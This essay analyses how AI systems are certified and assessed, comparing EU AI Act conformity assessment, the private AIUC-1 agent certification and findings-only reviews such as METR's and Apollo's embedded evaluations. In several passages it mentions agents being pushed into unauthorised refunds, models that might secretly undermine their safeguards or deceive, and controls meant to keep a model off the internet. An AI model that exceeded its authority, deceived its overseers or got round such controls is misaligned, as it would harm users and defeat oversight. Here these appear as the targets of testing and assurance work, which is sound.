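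The guidance also has a short passage on devices that use machine learning. Some of it is specific, such as the requirement that test data be representative and independent of the training data. But it also calls for evidence of compliance with the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, which cover areas including human oversight, fairness, and societal and environmental well-being. These guidelines are neither a law nor a technical standard, and a manufacturer might reasonably ask what result would count as a pass on societal well-being. Under the MDCG's approach, a notified body may consider such a document but should base its verdict on the legal requirements.

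Published AI standards do not remove the problem either. Team-NB warned in *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that the general AI standards then available could not count as the state of the art "in their entirety". Each assessor would have to pick the parts it considered sound, and assessors might pick different parts.

Commercial pressure could widen these differences, since a provider of biometric systems may generally choose any notified body and has a reason to prefer a lenient one. The AI Act offers some protection by requiring notified bodies to tell one another when they refuse, suspend or withdraw a certificate and to take part in a coordination group, and by letting the Commission investigate any whose competence is in doubt. These rules do not apply to evaluation providers outside the notified-body system, so a client who dislikes one provider's reading of the state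 of the art can hire another without telling anyone.

An independent assessor can partly make up for this by publishing its reasoning. It could list the standards, drafts and research it relied on, and the tests and pass marks it chose. A second assessor could then disagree with a specific choice.

### Criticism from accreditation staff

Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work for the German accreditation body DAkkS but wrote in a personal capacity, examined whether the Act's procedures suit AI. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, they matched each procedure to the products for which manufacturers may use it. They criticize how assessors examine products but do not object to the state of the art as a benchmark. Their criticism matters here because even a well-chosen benchmark is of little use if the assessor examines the wrong things.

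They argue that a single inspection of an AI system is often inconclusive. A system that keeps learning may get worse or more biased after the inspection, and an opaque one may behave in ways the inspector could not predict. Assessors therefore need to examine how the provider handles changes and unexpected behaviour, and to check the system again while it is in use.

The notified-body procedure for biometric systems largely meets this test, because it includes surveillance of the provider's quality management. Self-assessment, the route for most listed uses, has no comparable surveillance. Some procedures in older product laws, which also govern AI built into those products, include no audit of quality management either. Legislators designed these procedures mostly for physical goods, where the main worry is a fault in design or production.

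Jacobs and colleagues also criticised the Commission's first proposal for the 2026 amendments. The proposal would have added an assessment of quality management for AI in regulated products but removed the provisions on testing the AI system and examining its technical documentation. Under some product laws, an assessor could then have approved the organisation without testing the AI. Legislators agreed on the final text after Jacobs and colleagues had finished their article. It appears to meet their objection by requiring both the quality management assessment and the checks on the AI system.

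Another gap concerns custom-made medical devices. Under the AI Act, AI in a regulated product generally counts as high-risk only if the product law requires an outside assessment. The MDR exempts most custom-made devices from outside assessment, including some that it considers risky. Jacobs and colleagues point out that AI safety components in those devices therefore fall outside the Act's high-risk requirements. An assessor that judged such a device against the law would have fewer requirements to apply than the device's risks might suggest, and would need to tell the buyer so.

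### What notified bodies find difficult

Notified bodies accept that they can work without harmonised standards. Team-NB wrote in 2025 that the absence of these standards "may not be insurmountable", but that comparing a product with the state of the art takes more resources than checking it against one. Its members charge for assessments, so they may also benefit from longer ones. Their concern about resources is still credible because they expect too few notified bodies to meet demand.

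The amended AI Act requires notified bodies that already work under medical device law to apply for AI Act designation by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for AI in products begin. Team-NB doubts that both designation and the assessments can be finished in time, and expects late standards to make each assessment more complex.

Finding test data is another difficulty. To judge whether a diagnostic system is as accurate as current practice allows, an assessor may want to test it on patient records that the developer has never used. Notified bodies may run or commission such tests when the provider's documents are not convincing, but Team-NB says that good independent datasets are scarce and hard to obtain. The European Health Data Space, a planned EU system for sharing health records, should help eventually, though Team-NB does not expect it to be ready when the rules apply.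 Until then, an assessor may have to rely largely on the developer's own test results.

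## The view that a private scheme can publish its own criteria

An assessor who judges products against the state of the art has to choose a benchmark each time, but the owner of a certification scheme can choose criteria once and publish them with a date. The owner doesn't need a vote by national members or a citation in the Official Journal, so the criteria are final as soon as the owner adopts them. A certificate can then contain a complete and true conformity claim.

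Supporters also expect a private owner to revise its criteria faster than a committee can. The newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that official standards have not kept up with AI agents (systems that take actions as well as answer questions), and that organisations without a standard improvise, usually poorly. Its writer belongs to the consortium behind AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, and so is not neutral.

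The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) owns the scheme. Goldman (2025) reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that the start-up had launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors.

### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC publishes its criteria and a log of changes online. It also attached the 15 July 2026 edition to its *Response to Consultation*, sent that month to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. That edition has 51 requirements in six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. A company must, for example, limit the data its agent can access, keep logs and plan for failures. At least five requirements are optional, including those on quality management and on human review of high-risk outputs.

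AIUC develops the criteria with outside advice. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, lists itself, Stanford, MIT, Google Cloud and Cisco among the technical contributors.

Six of the requirements call for outside testing at least every three months. Testers attack the agent with hostile inputs and check for harmful answers, answers outside its intended subject, and invented facts. They also test for risks the company has listed and test how the agent uses tools such as payment systems.

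AIUC gives the Financial Stability Board a hypothetical example of an agent that might make an unauthorised refund. The company first restricts the agent to approved tools and limits the size or number of its transactions. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. The resulting report records the acceptance criteria, the findings, any repairs and the results of retesting.

The six testing requirements contain no numerical pass mark, so they would not determine whether an agent that made three unauthorised refunds in a thousand attempts had failed. AIUC expects each company to grade the severity of its risks by its own tolerance. As with prEN 18228, a buyer therefore needs the company's acceptance criteria to interpret the certificate.

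Some requirements may not involve a test. For catastrophic misuse, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, a company must "implement or document" guardrails. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and society. Zeltser also notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which agent to submit. AIUC proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026 and could add one to its own criteria.

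### Who tests, audits and certifies

AIUC does several jobs that separate organisations do in an accredited certification to ISO/IEC 42001.

| Task | Accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certification | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the criteria | ISO and the IEC | AIUC |
| Approves the auditors | A national accreditation body | AIUC |
| Audits the company's controls | The certification body | An audit firm approved by AIUC |
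| Tests the AI product | Not part of the certification | AIUC |
| Issues the certificate | The certification body | AIUC |

*What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by the audit firm Schellman, describes the process. AIUC's staff look for gaps in the client's policies and technical safeguards and help close them. AIUC then tests the agent, and the auditor examines the evidence and judges whether the client conforms. Most companies need four to eight weeks. According to Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services*, the audit report then goes to AIUC, which issues the certificate.

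ISO/IEC 17065, the standard on product certification, allows private criteria. A certification body may assess products against a formal standard or another document that sets requirements. The scheme's owner can be the certification body itself, a government or a trade association. It is therefore not irregular in itself for AIUC to write the criteria it certifies against.

Other rules in ISO/IEC 17065 would be harder for AIUC to meet. A certification body may not offer consultancy to the clients it certifies. AIUC helps clients update policies and carry out technical work before it tests them, which would probably count as consultancy. The person who decides on a certificate must also not have taken part in the evaluation, so AIUC would need separate staff for testing and for decisions. A private scheme owner has no general duty to follow ISO/IEC 17065, but a certification body must meet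 it to get national accreditation for product certification.

A companion document, ISO/IEC 17067, gives scheme owners guidance on designing and maintaining a scheme. For example, an owner might rely on a single test of a sample or add regular surveillance after certification, as AIUC does with its quarterly tests. In June 2026, ISO listed a new edition as a final draft that would replace the 2013 edition.

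### "Accredited" and "authorized" auditors

Schellman (2026) announced in February that it was the first auditor for AIUC-1. It called itself "accredited" in the headline and "authorized" in the first sentence. Both words refer to a status that AIUC grants, as Zeltser explains.

AIUC vets the audit firms it accredits. When Sensiba, another audit firm, announced its "provisional accreditation", it said that a witness audit was under way and that full accreditation would follow once the audit was complete. National accreditation bodies also observe auditors at work before accrediting them. Sensiba lists Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as the other firms in the scheme.

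Nobody outside the scheme checks AIUC's judgement. A national accreditation body, by contrast, works to an international standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and EU law forbids national accreditation bodies to compete with the certifiers they assess. AIUC both approves the auditors and issues the certificates that depend on their work. If it approved a weak auditor, no accreditation body would be responsible for noticing.

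Several of these firms also hold national accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, which makes the word "accredited" easy to misread. Schellman's announcement mentions its accreditation from the American body ANAB a few lines away from its new status under AIUC-1. BSI's web page *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers audits of operational controls for AIUC-1 and also advertises BSI's national accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001. Each statement can be accurate, but a reader may combine them and assume that the accreditation covers AIUC-1. The online guide *AIUC-1* combined them when it described Schellman as an "ANAB-accredited AIUC-1 auditor".

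A scheme owner could prevent most of this confusion by calling its auditors "approved by AIUC" and reserving "accredited" for national accreditation. It could also seek national accreditation, which the European Accreditation agreement permits for work against private criteria.

### What a buyer can find out

Companies with different products hold AIUC-1 certificates. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, was the first to earn one, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026). Recraft (2025) announced in December 2025 that it was the first image-generation company to do so. ConductAtlas' *Cursor Security Practices* (2026) records that in August 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, added AIUC-1 to the certifications on its security page.

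Anyone can read the criteria, but results are harder to obtain. Cursor offers its certificates and reports on request. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which sells AI customer service agents, advises buyers to ask for the report and not rely on the badge. The report should identify the certified product and the edition used, and give the evaluation results. Certificates usually cover particular products, so buyers who see only a company's name beside the badge cannot tell whether the agent they plan to use was tested.

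One of the requirements may even discourage publication. AIUC expects companies to control the release of technical details that could help attackers, and one of its examples is limiting public disclosure of performance metrics. Secrecy makes more sense for an attack that still works than for a summary of how often the agent failed each kind of test, which would help buyers without teaching anyone how to cause a failure.

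The Cloud Security Alliance has made it easier to check who holds an AIUC-1 certificate. Since June 2026, certified companies already in its public STAR Registry have been able to add the AIUC-1 mark to their entries. The registry is a partial list of certificate holders because adding the mark is optional. An entry can confirm a certificate, but it is not an independent endorsement of the scheme, because the alliance helped write AIUC-1.

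### AIUC's financial interest

AIUC makes money from certification and insurance for AI agents, and it told the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in outside assurance. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate them. That practice contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. He also cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who argues that AIUC's combination of roles creates a conflict of interest at every step.

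AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt their own business. This is a serious argument, since an insurer has to pay when a certified product fails, while an ordinary certifier may lose some reputation.

Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI, gives details that weaken the reply. Citing media reports, it says that AIUC is not a licensed insurer and that a partner, named as Beazley, issues the policies and pays the claims. AIUC designs and prices the insurance and earns commission. Part of the commission may depend on how many claims the insurer pays, so AIUC has something to lose, but less than a company that pays claims from its own capital.

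The incentive also applies only to agents that carry the insurance. If a certified company buys no policy, AIUC can earn money from the certification and pay nothing when the agent causes harm. Even with a policy, some harms never lead to a claim. For example, if an agent leaks a customer's personal data, the customer may not know where the leak came from.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes a stronger version of the insurance argument. It argues that developers of the most advanced AI should not choose their own safety auditors and should be required to buy liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own money on their assessments. AIUC-1, by contrast, is voluntary, and the vendor chooses its auditor. Zeltser warns that audit firms compete for repeat business, which can affect how closely they examine a client's evidence.

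Companies choose and pay their certifiers under ISO standards as well as under AIUC-1, but an accreditation body can suspend an ISO certifier that becomes too lenient. AIUC-1 has no such outside check, which is a more serious weakness than its reliance on client fees. AIUC could reduce this weakness without changing its business by publishing how many applicants fail, how many certificates it withdraws and how often insured agents cause losses. Those figures would also let outsiders see whether the insurance makes AIUC stricter.

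### Mappings and preparation for the AI Act

Private schemes often publish mappings, which pair their own requirements with related ones in official documents. According to the guide *AIUC-1*, AIUC has mapped its criteria to documents including the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. A mapping helps a company reuse evidence. For example, records of who can change an AI system may be useful in two audits.

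Such a mapping shows that two documents cover the same subject, but a reader may conclude that meeting one means meeting the other. Sensiba says that AIUC-1 "operationalizes" frameworks including the AI Act, which could easily suggest compliance. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have quality management, and it requires human oversight of those systems. AIUC-1 makes both quality management and human review of high-risk outputs optional, so a company could hold the certificate and still lack things the Act requires.

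Other sources are more careful. Fin and Mindgard say that certification does not by itself show compliance with the Act. AIUC describes the mapping it sent to the Financial Stability Board as illustrative and says it covers only portions of the board's recommended practices. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM to AIUC-1 Mapping* is meant to identify gaps as well as overlaps, which makes it harder to mistake for a certificate of conformity. It is intended to show companies with an AIUC-1 certificate what they still need to do to meet the alliance's own AI controls.

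Nemko, a testing and certification group, links its private mark more directly to European law. Nemko Digital's *AI Trust Mark in Practice* (2025) calls it risky to wait for harmonised standards and offers the company's AI Trust Mark as preparation for the AI Act. The mark connects the Act's requirements with ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework.

Nemko supports its advice with the example of the EU's Radio Equipment Directive, for which standards were also late. It says that companies that documented their work early had a smoother conformity assessment, though it gives no figures. The example is plausible, but it is better evidence for early documentation than for a mark, since a company can organise its records and find its gaps without one.

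The article explains the purpose of the AI Trust Mark but gives neither its criteria nor a pass mark. A buyer would learn less about what is being certified from the article alone than from AIUC's published requirements. The link through ISO/IEC 42001 is also weaker than it may appear, because the Commission found that standard unsuitable as the Act's quality management standard.

The article dates from November 2025, before legislators postponed the high-risk rules and CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286. A mark awarded then could accurately show that its holder had prepared for the law as it stood. Nemko would need to compare its criteria with the amended law and the new standard before describing the holder as ready for the Act today.

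### Certificates to changing editions

AIUC updates its criteria every quarter. Mindgard reports that the January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added controls for voice agents, which were spreading quickly. The second update of 2026 covered agents' permissions and the security of the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to outside tools. The European committee, by comparison, has completed one harmonised standard for the AI Act since 2023.

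This speed makes certificates harder to compare. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, a catalogue entry for the January 2026 edition, lists 49 controls, while the July edition has 51 requirements. The additions may be the requirements on leaked passwords and insecure generated code, which are numbered last in their groups. Both matter a great deal for coding agents, so a buyer comparing two of them would want to know which edition each had met.

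AIUC-1 certificates last 12 months and a new edition comes out each quarter, so certificates issued against four or five editions could be valid at once. The sources differ on what an existing certificate implies after a revision. The guide *AIUC-1* treats it as current to the latest quarterly edition, but Fin tells buyers to check which edition the assessor used, and Zeltser says the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Fin and Zeltser give the safer reading, since an auditor who examined a company's policies in January cannot have checked them against requirements that AIUC added in July.

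The quarterly tests keep part of the evidence up to date. AIUC can add new attacks to them without waiting for the next audit, and a certificate stays valid only if the certified company keeps up the testing. But Mindgard found no published repair procedure or grace period for a company that fails a test, so a buyer may not know whether a certificate remains valid while the company fixes a serious fault.

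AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board contains a partial solution. It said that records of an AI assessment could identify the version of the criteria, the configuration of the system, and the date and scope of testing. Cursor's list of certifications shows why this is needed. According to ConductAtlas, Cursor gives the edition year for ISO/IEC 27001:2022 and ISO/IEC 42001:2023 but lists only "AIUC-1", although AIUC's criteria change far more often. If AIUC required every public claim of certification to include the edition and the date of the latest test, buyers could use its change log to see what an older certificate leaves out.

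## The view that assessors should report findings and issue no certificate

A tester who finds that an AI agent made three unauthorised refunds in a thousand attempts can truthfully report the result, the method and the agent's version. Neither AIUC-1 nor prEN 18228 sets a limit that would make this a pass or a fail. On this view, the tester should publish the result without issuing a certificate, because a certificate would imply that the agent met a limit that nobody has agreed on.

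A findings report contains most parts of a complete conformity claim. It names the system, the date and the assessor, but it describes methods instead of citing criteria and gives no verdict. Unlike the FDA's reviewers, many readers of a public report lack the expertise to judge the evidence and the power to keep the product off the market.

The assessor can still draw conclusions, for instance that a risk is low or that a monitoring system misses a certain kind of attack. Readers can compare such conclusions with the evidence.

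### Evidence before standards

Cotra (2026) makes the fullest argument for this approach in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, but wrote in a personal capacity. She thinks the industry will probably need shared technical standards to keep the risk of people losing control of AI systems acceptably low. But she thinks nobody can write those standards well yet, because researchers lack a common understanding of how large the risk is now, what companies do about it and whether their efforts work.

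Cotra expects little from attempts to verify companies' own safety claims, because the claims are too vague for an outsider to confirm or refute. She wants outside investigators to form hypotheses, look for evidence in many ways and publish as much of it as they can. Rival companies could then try each other's safety methods, and scientists outside the industry, who gain less from fast progress, could join the debate about standards. Readers could tell good evaluators from bad ones, which would make it harder for a company to benefit from hiring a friendly one.

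That last benefit matters for an evaluation provider that has no accreditation, since published evidence gives outsiders some way to check its work. The argument is less convincing for ordinary products. Hospitals, for example, already know how to count the tumours a diagnostic program misses. They may disagree about how many misses are tolerable, but they can settle that without a new science of risk.

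The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, raised a related objection to OpenAI's proposed framework for federal AI legislation, which included third-party audits. The institute said that the audits and other important requirements depended on earlier steps that OpenAI had not spelled out, even though the proposal looked like a list of duties.

### The British government's caution

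The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compares three ways to improve the quality of firms that assess AI for others: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes that assessors use (such as bias audits), and accrediting the firms. It leaves the certification of AI products out of scope.

The government decided to start with individuals. Best practice in assessing AI is still emerging, and the government warned that certifying a process might imply "consensus where it does not exist". A certificate would also make it harder for a firm to update its methods. Accrediting firms would have little effect in the near term, because the few standards they could certify against were narrow.

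UKAS takes a more positive view and describes its accreditation work on ISO/IEC 42001 as vital to carrying out the roadmap. The government mentioned that work as an early example, but said existing efforts were limited in scope.

The government's warning is about assessors' methods, not the products they assess, but it still supports the findings-only view. A verdict on a system's bias is doubtful if experts disagree about both how to measure bias and how much to allow. The government did not ask assessors to stop issuing certificates, though. It expected process certification and accreditation to become useful as the market matured.

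The roadmap also gives a reason for caution about findings, citing a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. An assessor who honestly reports the result of a bad metric can still mislead a buyer, so assessors need to justify their methods even when they give no verdict.

### METR's access to Anthropic

Assessors told the British government that they often struggled to get the information they needed. Anthropic and OpenAI, which build some of the most capable AI models, have recently given a few assessors much more of it.

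Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR staff had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but it cannot veto the results, a point also reported in Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

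Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or has commercial value. It therefore wants evaluators to see the material and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions". These terms do not provide for a certificate. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

METR published two documents about Anthropic on 5 November. One assesses how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The other, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examines part of the company's account of the dangers its models pose. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low. This is an expert judgement about a risk, and METR did not present it as a finding that the models met a standard.

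### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI has long invited outside teams to test models with their own methods, for example before it released GPT-5. It announced a closer arrangement with four organisations on 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and on OpenAI's terms as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

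| Assessor | What it examines | What it will publish | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations | It needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees tell it |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its own findings, subject to redaction | The first phase covers only that run |
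| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | A report on released models | It may not publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays before publication. None of the agreements provides for a certificate or an overall pass-or-fail result.

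Apollo Research's assignment at OpenAI is nevertheless close to a verdict. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months there assessing four claims. One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, meaning that they have not tried to undermine the safeguards meant to control them. One confirmed attempt would disprove this claim, so Apollo needs no standard or pass mark to reject it. Confirming the claim is harder, because finding no attempts in the records does not prove that there were none.

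Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can study selected models, internal tests and transcripts, including the raw text of a model's reasoning. OpenAI pays for computing but does not pay Transluce or its staff. The people Transluce sends need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish those requests and OpenAI's answers. It will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on unpublished evidence.

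Some researchers consider this access too limited. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said employees help assessors find their blind spots.

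OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce, however, plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Such a record matters more here than in an ordinary audit, because readers who do not know what an assessor could not see may take a lack of findings on a subject as good news.

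### Findings without the evidence

Cotra's argument depends on readers being able to judge the evidence for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how difficult this can be. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

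In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) objected that the public had received the verdict without the evidence. The criticism is fair, although Anthropic's reason for secrecy may be sound. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second opinion would be most useful. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, much as they trust a certification body's, but they have no published requirement to help them interpret it.

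METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its power to redact and whether the findings depended on the missing material. It also listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. These disclosures let readers distinguish between reports. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. An evaluation provider that plans to publish findings should secure a similar right before it starts work, while it can still decline the job.

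Apollo's terms bar OpenAI from asking for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but in the meantime buyers may rely on a system with a known fault.

An assessor's independence matters more when the evidence is secret. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that the company can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accreditation body would examine such ties at a certification body, but no equivalent organisation oversees METR. None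 of this shows that METR's findings are wrong.

### Audits that come before their criteria

In September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Companies put controls in place, an internal team checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of the board oversees the arrangement.

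The White House has since set deadlines of 31 December 2026 for the companies to hire outside auditors and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). An auditor may therefore have a client but no common standard for at least a month. During that time, it can list the company's controls and test whether they do what the company intends. For example, if a control is supposed to stop a model from reaching the open internet, the auditor can try to get the model past it. But the auditor could not yet say that the controls as a whole meet the accord's minimum.

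The January standards concern a company's controls, so, as with EN 18286, a company could meet them while questions about the safety of its models remained open. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they may help write the criteria for their own audits. The accord creates no legal duty, and President Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

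OpenAI says its four agreements fulfill its commitments under the accord, a claim Mowshowitz finds plausible. But each agreement covers only selected subjects. Transluce, for example, examines internal tests but not the full set of controls against cyberattacks or biological threats. OpenAI could truthfully say that it has engaged outside assessors, but these pilots alone would not support a claim that outsiders have found its controls adequate.

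Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Paypers, a trade publication, describes the law as similar to California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks. These frameworks set out which dangers a developer looks for and how it will respond to them. An Illinois auditor will therefore probably compare a developer's conduct with its own framework, unless a common standard appears first.

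### Buyers and regulators still have to decide

Critics of findings-only assessment say that somebody must eventually make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to allow a product on the market or buy software for a hospital. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, from the British technology trade association techUK, reports that investors now require evidence of AI assurance, insurers consider it when deciding on coverage, and procurement teams are starting to write AI governance into contracts.

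These customers do not all need the same answer. An insurer can charge more for an agent that fails more often, so it may find a failure rate more useful than a certificate. A procurement officer comparing twenty suppliers without technical help may ignore long reports. The officer could partly solve this by setting a limit in the tender, such as one unauthorised refund per thousand attempts. The assessor could then report whether the agent met that buyer's limit under the stated test, without implying that anyone else had accepted the limit.

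Critics also expect readers to turn findings into a verdict, whatever the assessor intends. Some evidence suggests that people act on findings without a certificate. NPR reported that METR's work on Anthropic's use of AI in research had raised concern in the field, and that some people had called for new regulation. A company's marketing staff could also quote the conclusion that catastrophic risks were low and leave out the rest.

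METR agreed that the risks were low but added, in the same sentence, that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold. Putting its main reservation there made it harder to quote the reassurance alone. If assessors leave such summaries to their clients, the clients will probably write more flattering ones.

### A developer's own framework as the criterion

Many developers have already published safety frameworks, so an assessor could check a system against one of these while the standards are still being drafted. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seemed to have something like this in mind when he proposed embedded evaluators who would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". A certificate of adherence would name the framework and its version, so the assessor would have something definite to check.

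METR's review of Anthropic's August Risk Report is a useful test because the company had set an early warning threshold in advance. The threshold appears to be whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's research. According to Brinsa, Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company was less certain in the private version of the report. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the overall effect exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

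The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the estimate, so an auditor who had to answer yes or no would have sounded more certain than the evidence allowed. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". An auditor can write "roughly two" in a findings report, but not easily in a certificate.

The threshold also turned out to be a poor guide to danger. METR thought Anthropic might have crossed it while catastrophic risk was still low. That may be reasonable for an early warning, which should come before the danger is serious. But a buyer who learned only whether a company had complied with its framework might mistakenly treat compliance as proof that its models were safe, or a breach as proof that they were unsafe.

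A developer can also choose an easy threshold or change an inconvenient one. Even the documents that apply a framework may change during a review. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of Anthropic's February Risk Report because it expected the company to revise the public text. It promised another review if further changes affected its opinion.

The framework was still useful because Anthropic had committed to a threshold beforehand, which allowed METR to challenge the company's reading of it. An assessor can therefore use a framework to judge whether a developer kept its commitments, provided that the assessor names the version, quotes the threshold and gives the margin of uncertainty. The statement that a developer "met its own framework" would then be true and checkable, whereas "met safety requirements" would suggest that someone other than the developer had decided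 what safety requires.

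## How much drafts change, and what happens to certificates when they do

A report that a company met a draft stays true after the committee rewrites the text, but it becomes less useful to buyers. Few people have measured how much drafts change, so it is hard to say how quickly this happens. The Wi-Fi Alliance changed its core requirements only once between its draft and final programmes, and that change made them easier to meet, but the Alliance wrote its own tests. For the AI Act, the only complete case is EN 18286, the quality management standard.

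### From prEN 18286 to EN 18286

The Greek standards body has put the October 2025 enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), online for free, but the published standard is on sale. Anyone comparing the two without buying it has to rely on the published standard's scope, which catalogues reprint, and on descriptions by people who have worked with later versions of the text.

The number of altered words would be a poor measure of how much a draft has changed. European standards use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. Under the enquiry draft, a company "should" consider consulting people whose fundamental rights its AI system may affect. If the committee had changed that one word to "shall", a company that had never considered consulting them would no longer have conformed.

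Many other corrections would be editorial and would not change what a company has to do. The enquiry draft refers to a clause 4.6 that does not exist. It once gives the number of the risk management standard as prEN 18288 instead of prEN 18228, and it uses prEN 18284 for both the standard on datasets and one on conformity assessment.

The table lists the differences that public sources reveal.

| Point | Enquiry draft, October 2025 | Later text | Possible effect on a company assessed against the draft |
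|---|---|---|---|
| Activities in the scope | Definition, implementation, maintenance and improvement of the system | "Improvement" is gone | Perhaps a lighter duty |
| Intended users in the scope | Organisations that provide AI systems | Primarily providers of high-risk systems | The result may mean less for other companies |
| Definition of "provider" | One explanatory note | At least two notes | A narrower reading of who the requirements address |
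| Numbered subclauses in clauses 4 to 10 | 30 | Apparently 32 | Unknown without both texts |

The new scope appears in the iTeh Standards catalogue, and CEN-CENELEC's publication announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), also leaves out "improvement". The last two rows come from *EN 18286*, a set of webinar slides by three BSI employees (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026). One slide sorts the clauses by how well they suit companies whose AI is not high-risk. It includes four subclause numbers that the enquiry draft lacks (7.4, 8.8, 8.9 and 9.7) and omits two that the draft has (10.3 and 10.4).

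The missing subclause, 10.3, covered improvement. Its absence and the new scope suggest that the committee cut or moved the material on continual improvement. The enquiry draft required a company to "continually improve" its quality management system, which is a common requirement in ISO standards but not one in Article 17 of the AI Act. A company that had met the draft would still pass if the committee dropped this requirement, and nothing of substance changed if the committee only moved it to another clause. The slides mix old and new clause numbers, so it is unclear from them which happened.

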